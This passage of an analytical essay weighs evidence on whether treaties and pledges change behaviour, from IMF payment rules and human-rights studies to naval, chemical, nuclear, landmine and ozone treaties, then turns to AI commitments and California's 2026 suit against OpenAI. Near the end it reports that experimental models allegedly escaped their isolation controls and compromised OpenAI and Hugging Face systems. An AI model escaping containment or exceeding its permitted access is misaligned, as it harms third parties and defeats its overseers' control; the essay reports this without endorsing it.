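The review was also not mainly about arms control. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, described it as a study of how international law affects health and the conditions that shape it. The plan makes some of the findings more credible because the researchers had committed in advance to comparing policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, rather than choosing those comparisons after seeing the results.

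Surprisingly, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human-rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for breaking them. However, MIT News reports that Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons looked for such rewards and found no hard data that governments receive them. Nielsen thinks domestic politics is a likelier motive, with semi-autocratic leaders signing to appease a growing opposition. The effect of the children's convention is hard to test because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves researchers almost no countries outside it for comparison.

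### Enforcement and the moment of signing

In areas other than trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature of treaties associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Poirier and Hoffman therefore conclude that future treaties in those other areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Their advice goes well beyond the evidence. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. Some other difference between those two and the rest could explain why they did better. No security treaty in the review had enforcement, so the review offers no direct evidence on whether penalties would improve a security treaty. The result also depends on what counts as enforcement. The original plan counted "naming and shaming", but the published review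 counted only a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

Poirier adds that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Trade agreements may be partly self-enforcing, because a government that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, whether or not the treaty contains a sanctions clause, and its own exporters to complain. A review that classifies treaties by their text would miss this. The finding therefore may not contradict Downs and colleagues, who used trade as their main example of rules that needed stronger penalties as they became more demanding.

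Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also did better, as did those negotiated through economic bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiators at large conferences may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. That is plausible, but economic bodies mostly produce economic treaties, so a forum's subject may matter more than its size.

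The review's finding on timing is the most relevant to whether commitments need penalties. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest effects. Those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman's team infers that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation, as officials, campaigners and journalists influence governments during the negotiations, and less through the legal duty that follows.

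People who believe in unenforced commitments can point out that states changed before anyone could have penalised them. Sceptics can reply that the effect had disappeared by the time the treaty became law, and that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already begun to change their policies for other reasons. The effect would then look largest around the signing even if the negotiations had persuaded nobody.

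### The dispute over the IMF's payment rules

Political scientists have debated that explanation in detail using the example of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. A government running short of foreign currency has an obvious reason to break the promise. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting the article or punish them for declining, and those that accept it cannot formally withdraw.

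In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons argued that governments sign to reassure markets, because breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, non-signatories restricted payments in 76% of observations and signatories in 26%. After accounting for measurable differences such as economic growth and currency reserves, she estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

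Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that much of the remaining difference came from something Simmons had not measured, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. This fits the IMF's usual practice of urging members to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Other things being equal, countries were least likely to restrict payments in the year they signed.

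Von Stein then used a selection model to separate the effect of signing from these hidden differences. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing made it 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. From the second year on, signing made almost no difference. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because joining takes enough effort to put off governments that don't intend to comply. This screening helps investors identify which governments are serious, but it would do little to restrain a government that later changed its mind.

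In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) objected that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, those that expect to break it will avoid making it, so a binding treaty should screen out some countries. They also argued that the treaty could have caused the changes before signing, if governments were making sure they could keep their word.

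Von Stein had already considered this second argument and found it hard to reconcile with the fact that countries were more likely to have restrictions in later years than in the year they signed. A government that cared so much about its reputation would be foolish to bring restrictions back soon after signing. Simmons and Hopkins could answer that even a government that means to comply may face an unforeseen crisis. The data can't fully settle the point, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have done without Article VIII.

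Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after a country signed, which perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory. A model with such a variable has no valid best estimate, although some software prints one anyway. Simmons and Hopkins also changed one assumption at a time to see what had lowered the estimate. Allowing for hidden selection reduced the estimate only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. Most of the drop from Simmons's 27 points came from other choices, chiefly how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. This weakens von Stein's conclusion, but it also shows that Simmons's figure depended on a technical choice that another careful researcher might have made differently.

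They then made a new estimate by matching. They compared 66 countries that signed with 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. Few of these periods were comparable, since the estimated chance of signing averaged 43% for the signatories and 2% for the rest. The researchers also accounted for political will, using whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital and joined the main trade agreement. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

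In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, which includes both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27. The matching is therefore good evidence that signing had some effect, but not of how large it was. It also leaves out about 20 signatories that had no close match.

Thirteen years later, Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the case with a model that allowed for hidden factors but made less rigid assumptions about them. They found that Article VIII had both screened states and constrained them. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had estimated, but it lasted much longer. Because their study covers the same case, it is a better analysis of old evidence rather than independent confirmation.

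The most likely reading is that a written commitment without a formal penalty moderately changed what governments did. This is evidence against the strict sceptics. It is weaker evidence that a secret or technical promise would have the same effect, because banks and traders notice quickly when a government blocks payments, and they have their own money at stake.

### Human-rights treaties and the nuclear treaty

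Results for human rights are less encouraging and harder to interpret. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly four decades in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several whose ratification seemed to be associated with worse ones. She suggested that ratifying a treaty may reduce the pressure on a government to improve. Critics of AI pledges similarly fear that pledges reduce the pressure for legislation.

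Her study was vulnerable to the selection effect, since a government may ratify a treaty because its record is under attack. It also relied on ratings drawn from reports by human-rights monitors. Christopher Fariss, another political scientist, later argued that monitors had become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct earned a worse rating than before. When he adjusted for this, he found that ratification was generally associated with better treatment of people, so the change in measurement was enough to reverse the apparent direction of the effect. Simmons's later work found gains mostly where citizens could organise and sue, which suggests that a single average for all countries may hide considerable differences between them.

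Down To Earth describes similarly contradictory findings on the convention against torture. One study found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that signing made torture more likely. Newer reviews have not resolved the difficulty. *The effects of international human rights treaties on the population's health* (Nichele and Ferreira, 2025) reviews studies of nine treaties, but it examines whether ratification is associated with health, and an association may come from existing differences between countries that ratify and those that don't.

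The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to what people have in mind for AI, and studies of its effect disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, listed 13 earlier statistical studies. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of these found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu then made their own estimate, correcting for the likelihood that states with little interest in nuclear weapons were more willing to join, and still found that ratifying made a state less likely to pursue them.

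The direction of that effect is more certain than its size, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of another state building a bomb were 2% a year without a treaty and 1% with one. Over 50 years, that would mean an average of one new nuclear state without the treaty and half of one with it. Nobody could tell from the historical record whether the treaty had worked, even though halving the risk would be a great achievement.

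CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* mentions in the treaty's favour that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But most of the inspected countries may never have wanted them.

### From an average to a new treaty

Hoffman's review suggests that security treaties without penalties have little effect on average. But the effects of individual treaties can vary widely. If nine treaties change nothing and a tenth cuts some harm by half, the average reduction is 5%, which may be statistically indistinguishable from zero. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty wants to know whether that treaty is more like the nine or the tenth.

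It isn't clear which of the 53 treaties an agreement on frontier AI would most resemble. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of large models, it would be a security treaty, and security treaties did badly in the review. But the negotiating group would be very small, and small groups were associated with better results. If each country could respond to a breach by cutting off chips or other goods, the agreement would also have some of the reciprocity that may explain the success of trade treaties.

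The averages also don't predict what would happen if negotiators added an enforcement clause to a treaty that lacked one, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Forcing the clause on reluctant states could strengthen the treaty, but it could also drive them away or lead them to weaken its other terms.

Researchers can sometimes test a single treaty without a comparison group of non-members, by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened after the treaty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used this method on a treaty that most countries had joined, and found no evidence that it had sped up the worldwide decline in smoking. Such a forecast is plausible for smoking because habits change slowly. AI development changes so quickly that a forecast of what companies would have built without a treaty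 would be little better than a guess.

Governments that want to know whether an AI treaty worked would have to start collecting data before they negotiate it. In the IMF case, behaviour had begun to change about four years before countries signed. If researchers start recording safety tests and the size of training runs only when the treaty is signed, they will miss any changes that states and companies made during the talks, and may not be able to tell whether signing had any further effect.

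## What happened to arms-control treaties and the ozone treaty

The histories of individual treaties are more useful than an average over many treaties for explaining why one agreement held while another fell apart. They are particularly useful on how others could check whether a promise was kept and what a party lost by breaking it.

### Battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy fixed the relative size of their battleship fleets. For every five tons that Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. They also agreed to scrap dozens of finished or half-built ships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new ones for ten years.

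The three largest navies all had reasons to save money. Costlow, writing for the think tank NIPP, notes that a global downturn in the early 1920s threatened funding for their building programmes. Japan also expected a military benefit. Its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

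The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another when they began a new ship and how large it would be, and a battleship is hard to hide because it takes years to build. The treaty set no formal penalty either, but Japan knew that the United States could outbuild it in an open race. This was enough to limit the number of battleships. It worked less well for cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The powers competed to build more of them, and Japan and Italy built some that were heavier than they admitted.

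Japan's navy came to resent the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the treaty. In its note, which the U.S. State Department has published, Japan called for an end to the ratio system. It had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none agreed. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and concealed its true size from other navies.

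The ending fits Gray's paradox, since the limits disappeared once Japan wanted to challenge the other powers. But they had held for more than a decade, which is a long time for an agreement among rivals about their most important weapons. The treaty's share of the restraint is uncertain, because tight budgets might have forced some of the same cuts.

### The ban on war

The parties to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, eventually 63 of them, made a much larger promise with weaker enforcement. They renounced war but set no penalty for breaking the pact and created no body to decide who had started a war. Invasions were easy to detect, but Japan still seized Manchuria in 1931 and kept it until 1945.

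Oona Hathaway, whose study of human-rights treaties produced discouraging results, thinks the Kellogg-Briand Pact succeeded in the long run. She and fellow law professor Scott Shapiro argue in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked* that it ended the legal right to keep conquered land. They counted territorial conquests since 1816. Before the pact, there was about one every ten months, and the average state had a 1.33% chance of suffering one in a given year. Since the Second World War, there has been about one every four years, the yearly chance has fallen to 0.17%, and the area taken each year has fallen by about 95%.

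The two decades after the pact are a problem for this argument. By Hathaway and Shapiro's own count, states made 1.21 conquests a year before the pact and 1.15 a year in those decades, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky points out in War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law*. The large drop came after 1948, and nuclear weapons, American power and new international institutions could also explain it.

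Hathaway and Shapiro put more weight on what happened to the conquests made in those two decades. The Allies reversed almost all of them, including some from long before the Second World War, although the Soviet Union kept territory. Gunitsky replies that the Allies could do this because the conquerors had lost the war, and asks whether the pact would have mattered if the conquerors had won.

The historian Nicholas Mulder, in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, objects to the starting point as well. He finds only two forcible transfers of territory between March 1921 and April 1928, together about the size of Rhode Island. If conquest had almost stopped seven years before the pact, the pact can't have stopped it. Mulder thinks the great powers signed because existing borders suited them, which would be a selection effect. The politics blog Duck of Minerva relays another objection, that the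 data omit failed attempts to seize land, so some of the decline might reflect fewer successes rather than fewer attacks.

A weaker claim is easier to defend. According to ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 15*, Hathaway and Shapiro concede that the pact took time to work and that later institutions helped, but they consider the pact the precondition for those institutions. The United Nations Charter contains a similar ban, and Hathaway and Patrick (2025) observe in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* that states that break it usually feel obliged to justify themselves, most often by claiming self-defence. They also accept that nuclear deterrence and trade helped restrain the great powers.

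The ban may now be weakening. Hathaway and Patrick cite Russia's war in Ukraine and President Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland, and Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) similarly warn about Trump's threats in *Might Unmakes Right*. Gunitsky had already asked why the legal order would be so fragile without American support if law rather than American power had produced the peace.

### Germs and gas

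The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are easier to compare because each bans a whole class of weapon and nearly every state has joined both. However, only the chemical convention has inspectors.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use. They may keep small amounts for peaceful work such as making vaccines, so a weapons laboratory can look much like a medical one. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention required little of the United States, because President Nixon had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969.

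The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to hide work that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

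President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention then spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and members may not sell certain chemicals to states outside the convention. By July 2023, when the United States finished, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. Russia and the United States both finished years late.

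Inspectors can check what a state declares more easily than they can find what it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017. Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. In 2018 someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain held the Russian state responsible, which Russia denied.

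The consequences of these breaches were uneven. The United States struck Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Western governments expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. None of this removed either government from power or reliably stopped further breaches.

Gas has limited value against a modern army with masks and protective suits, so most states lost little by giving it up. It is more useful to a government attacking civilians, rebels or a single exile, and the convention failed to prevent these uses. A few grams of nerve agent can kill a person and are much easier to hide than the tonnes an army needs.

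### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, covers weapons that could decide a state's survival. Most members promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Iraq exploited this by building a secret programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Its discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led the agency to start taking swabs, which can reveal traces of undeclared work, and to approve the Additional Protocol in 1997. Under this extra agreement, states disclose more and inspectors can visit more places. More than 140 states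 have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, so a state planning to cheat can decline it.

The treaty failed differently in North Korea, because inspectors caught the problem early. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its known plutonium programme in 1994 in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first suspicious samples.

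The penalties were heavy but insufficient. North Korea has endured UN sanctions since 2006, but China, its main trading partner, has not wanted the government to fall. An attack on North Korea would have put Seoul, which is within range of its artillery, in great danger. Iraq suffered more, but a coalition went to war with it in 1991 for invading Kuwait, not for breaking the nuclear treaty.

These two cases show weaknesses in the treaty, but they are poor evidence about its overall effect, which statistical studies estimate from many more states.

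### Missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed unusually close inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, including 1,846 Soviet missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country stationed a team outside one of the other's missile plants. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

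In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American officials later said the tests had begun in 2008. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of its own breaches. The treaty had a commission for discussing complaints but no penalty for violations. Leaving it would let the United States build the same missiles, but would also let Russia build them openly. The United States left in August 2019, partly because China had never been bound by the treaty and had built many missiles of this type.

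New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has ended. It came into force in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine. American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024.

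This record suggests that the limits held after the inspections stopped. One reason may be that cheating offered little gain. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's force levels. Another may be that the United States could monitor Russian forces remotely, which is how it reached its finding about the warhead limit.

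In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump called it a good idea but did not formally reply. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. The treaty expired on 5 February. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the limits only while the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Such a conditional promise can work without a treaty.

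The United States and Russia could both expand their nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. It could also double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, though not quickly. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries used all their spare capacity, their arsenals could nearly double, but the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

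No replacement is in sight. Liang writes that the United States wants an agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal, but that China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) found no negotiations under way in July. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, DeCamp (2026) reports that the Kremlin said at the end of September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

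Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, signed up to a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's remark that nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration also requires very little change, since a government could keep to it without giving up any warheads.

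### Landmines

Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. They report each year on their stocks, and campaigners publish their own findings. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, and the main consequence of a breach is criticism. Members have nevertheless destroyed more than 50 million stored mines.

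The treaty also seems to have influenced at least one state that never joined, the United States. For more than two decades, the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and used such mines in only one known incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It sent no banned mines to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this record and a December 2025 directive that reverses much of the policy. The United States may also have had other reasons for its restraint.

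Five of the landmine ban treaty's 166 members gave notice in summer 2025 that they would leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December. Finland's exit was set for 10 January 2026 and Poland's for 20 February, according to MAG, a mine-clearing charity. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the separate ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, a withdrawal that Human Rights Watch's *leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) calls unprecedented.

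Ukraine could not do the same, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. It had used mines heavily against the Russian invasion despite its promise, and in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this, pointing out that the treaty does not allow suspension. *Legality and Reality* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, calls Ukraine's legal argument weak, since the treaty exists to restrict mines in war and a war hardly counts as an unforeseen change of circumstances.

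Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The five withdrawals can't explain much of that rise, because the first three took effect only four days before the year ended. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria. Any harm from the withdrawals would come later, since Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

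### Whether lawful withdrawal is a failure

A state that withdraws from a treaty with proper notice has not broken its promise, because the treaty allowed withdrawal. Governments may also accept stricter limits if they know they can leave in an emergency. Open withdrawal is far less dangerous to other states than secret cheating. The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention, and its membership helped to hide its biological weapons programme.

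Critics of the landmine withdrawals argue that the treaty was written for war. Mines Action Canada quotes Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as saying that leaving when a conflict may be near shows "remarkably bad faith". A wartime rule protects few people if states keep it only while they expect peace. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment before reaching the most dangerous capability levels raises the same objection.

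The treaty's exit rule was meant to stop states from leaving during a war, but it seems to have encouraged some to leave earlier. According to ICDS, Ukraine's inability to withdraw helps explain why its neighbours left while they still lawfully could.

Withdrawal does less damage if the notice period is long compared with the time other states need to respond. Japan gave two years' notice, and a battleship took several years to build, so its rivals had time to start building their own. North Korea had to give only three months' notice and already had plutonium it had produced as a member. The United States, by contrast, left the INF Treaty in response to what it considered a breach, and ending restraint in this way may be the only penalty a treaty has.

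When a state lawfully withdraws, the treaty fails to bind it from that point on, but withdrawal does not undo what the treaty achieved before. The mines that Finland and Poland destroyed as members are still gone, although both can now make new ones.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 and 1992 they agreed to phase them out completely, which rich countries had to do by 1996. The treaty's 198 parties have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 condition around 2040.

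Three arrangements made the ozone treaty easier to join and costlier to stay out of. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and later some products containing CFCs, so countries outside the treaty lost customers and suppliers as others joined. Rich members set up a fund in 1990 that has paid billions of dollars to help poorer members convert their factories. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply.

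Substitutes also helped. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it could sell their replacements. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before the treaty, so the first targets were easier for it to meet than for countries that had done nothing.

Scientists can also detect a breach without entering a factory, because CFCs accumulate in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Detection took years, but no formal fine was needed, partly because the Chinese government had little interest in protecting small foam manufacturers. A government that had ordered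 the production itself would have been harder to persuade.

### What the cases have in common

The table simplifies nine treaties and involves some judgement, particularly about military value.

| Treaty | Parties | Could others detect a breach? | Cost of a breach | Military value of what states gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Yes for battleships, less so for their weight | A race with a richer rival | High | Mostly held, then Japan left |
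| Kellogg–Briand Pact | 63 | Yes | No set penalty | Very high | Broken within three years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Rarely | Very little | Uncertain | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Yes for large declared stocks, less so for small ones | Sanctions, sometimes air strikes | Low for most armies | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |
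| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | Poorly at secret sites until the 1990s | Sanctions and isolation | Very high for threatened states | Few members built weapons |
| INF Treaty | 2 at signing | Yes until 2001, less so afterwards | The end of the treaty | Moderate | Missiles destroyed, then collapse |
| New START | 2 | Yes, and fairly well without inspectors | The other side's freedom to expand | Low, because limits were near existing plans | Mostly held until it expired |
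| Mine Ban Treaty | 166 before the exits | Partly | Criticism | Low in peacetime, higher near Russia | Large stocks destroyed, five exits |
| Montreal Protocol | 198 | Yes, from air samples | Loss of trade and aid | None | Nearly complete phase-out |

Agreements tended to succeed most when others could detect a serious breach and states gave up something of little military value. Detection alone was not enough, as the Kellogg–Briand Pact and North Korea show. The consequences of a breach usually came from other states' responses rather than from penalties in the treaty, so they depended on whether those states were willing to act. The number of parties seems to matter less, although a two-state treaty ends when either state leaves, while the landmine ban survived five departures.

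The pattern fits the view that a treaty's design determines whether it works, but nine treaties are too few to prove it. Even if each of the four factors in the table were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, more than the number of treaties. These nine are also famous, often because they succeeded or failed dramatically, and obscure agreements might show a different pattern.

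The factors are also hard to separate. States accept inspectors more readily for weapons they can do without, partly because inspection can expose military secrets. Hindsight also affects judgements of how useful a weapon is. Battleships looked decisive in 1922 but much less so after carrier aircraft had sunk several of them, and many European governments thought landmines unnecessary until Russia invaded Ukraine.

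Changes within a single treaty are more informative, but the evidence is mixed. If the American dates are right, Russia began testing its banned missile about seven years after INF inspections ended, as one would expect if inspectors had been deterring it. But those inspectors went only to agreed sites and might have missed the tests. Under New START, both countries stayed close to the limits for years without inspections, but satellites could still count most of the launchers and neither country had much to gain by building more.

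## Whether law can make company promises enforceable

When a state breaks an arms treaty, usually only other states can penalise it. A company is subject to a government, and courts can fine it or order it to change its conduct. But breaking a promise to the public is rarely illegal in itself. A pledge such as the White House's Joint Commitment gains legal force only if it misleads people, if a statute or regulator adopts it, or if the company repeats it in a contract or a document for investors.

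### How a promise acquires legal force

Deception law punishes false claims, even those a company had no legal duty to make. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, but the claim must be one that can be false. A statement about current practice, such as "We monitor every test", meets this requirement because a leaked log could disprove it. A promise, such as "We will monitor every test", is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it, so a company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind would be hard to sue on this ground. It would also be hard to sue a company for calling its controls "robust", because courts often treat such words as sales talk.

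The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

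A pledge on a website is usually not a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. A bank or government department that buys access to a model can write the same promise into its contract and sue if the company breaks it. But the buyer will mostly be protecting its own interests, and may prefer to settle quietly.

Investors can sue over false statements in the documents a company uses to sell its shares, which encourages companies to give warnings more than to make promises. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning may help Anthropic defend against a lawsuit if a disaster ruins its share price, since buyers knew the risk,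 but it doesn't commit the company to preventing a disaster.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing whether a court will hold an AI company to its safety assurances. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Only one of his two legal claims depends on what OpenAI told the public.

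The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead removed safeguards from models under test, ignored or missed signs for several weeks that agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies.

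The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. This argument does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Paint makers settled a California nuisance case over lead paint for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

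Bonta also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. The gap would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full list, but weaker evidence if the company had said it was still investigating or if the two figures rest on different definitions of an incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

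In August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. It rejects the charge of secrecy, pointing out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This doesn't answer the charge of misleading the public, though it may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue. Bonta still has to prove his allegations in court.

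California wants a judge to stop the alleged practices and order OpenAI to remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. Finally, it asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a sum that means little until someone decides what counts as one violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
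|---|---|---|---|
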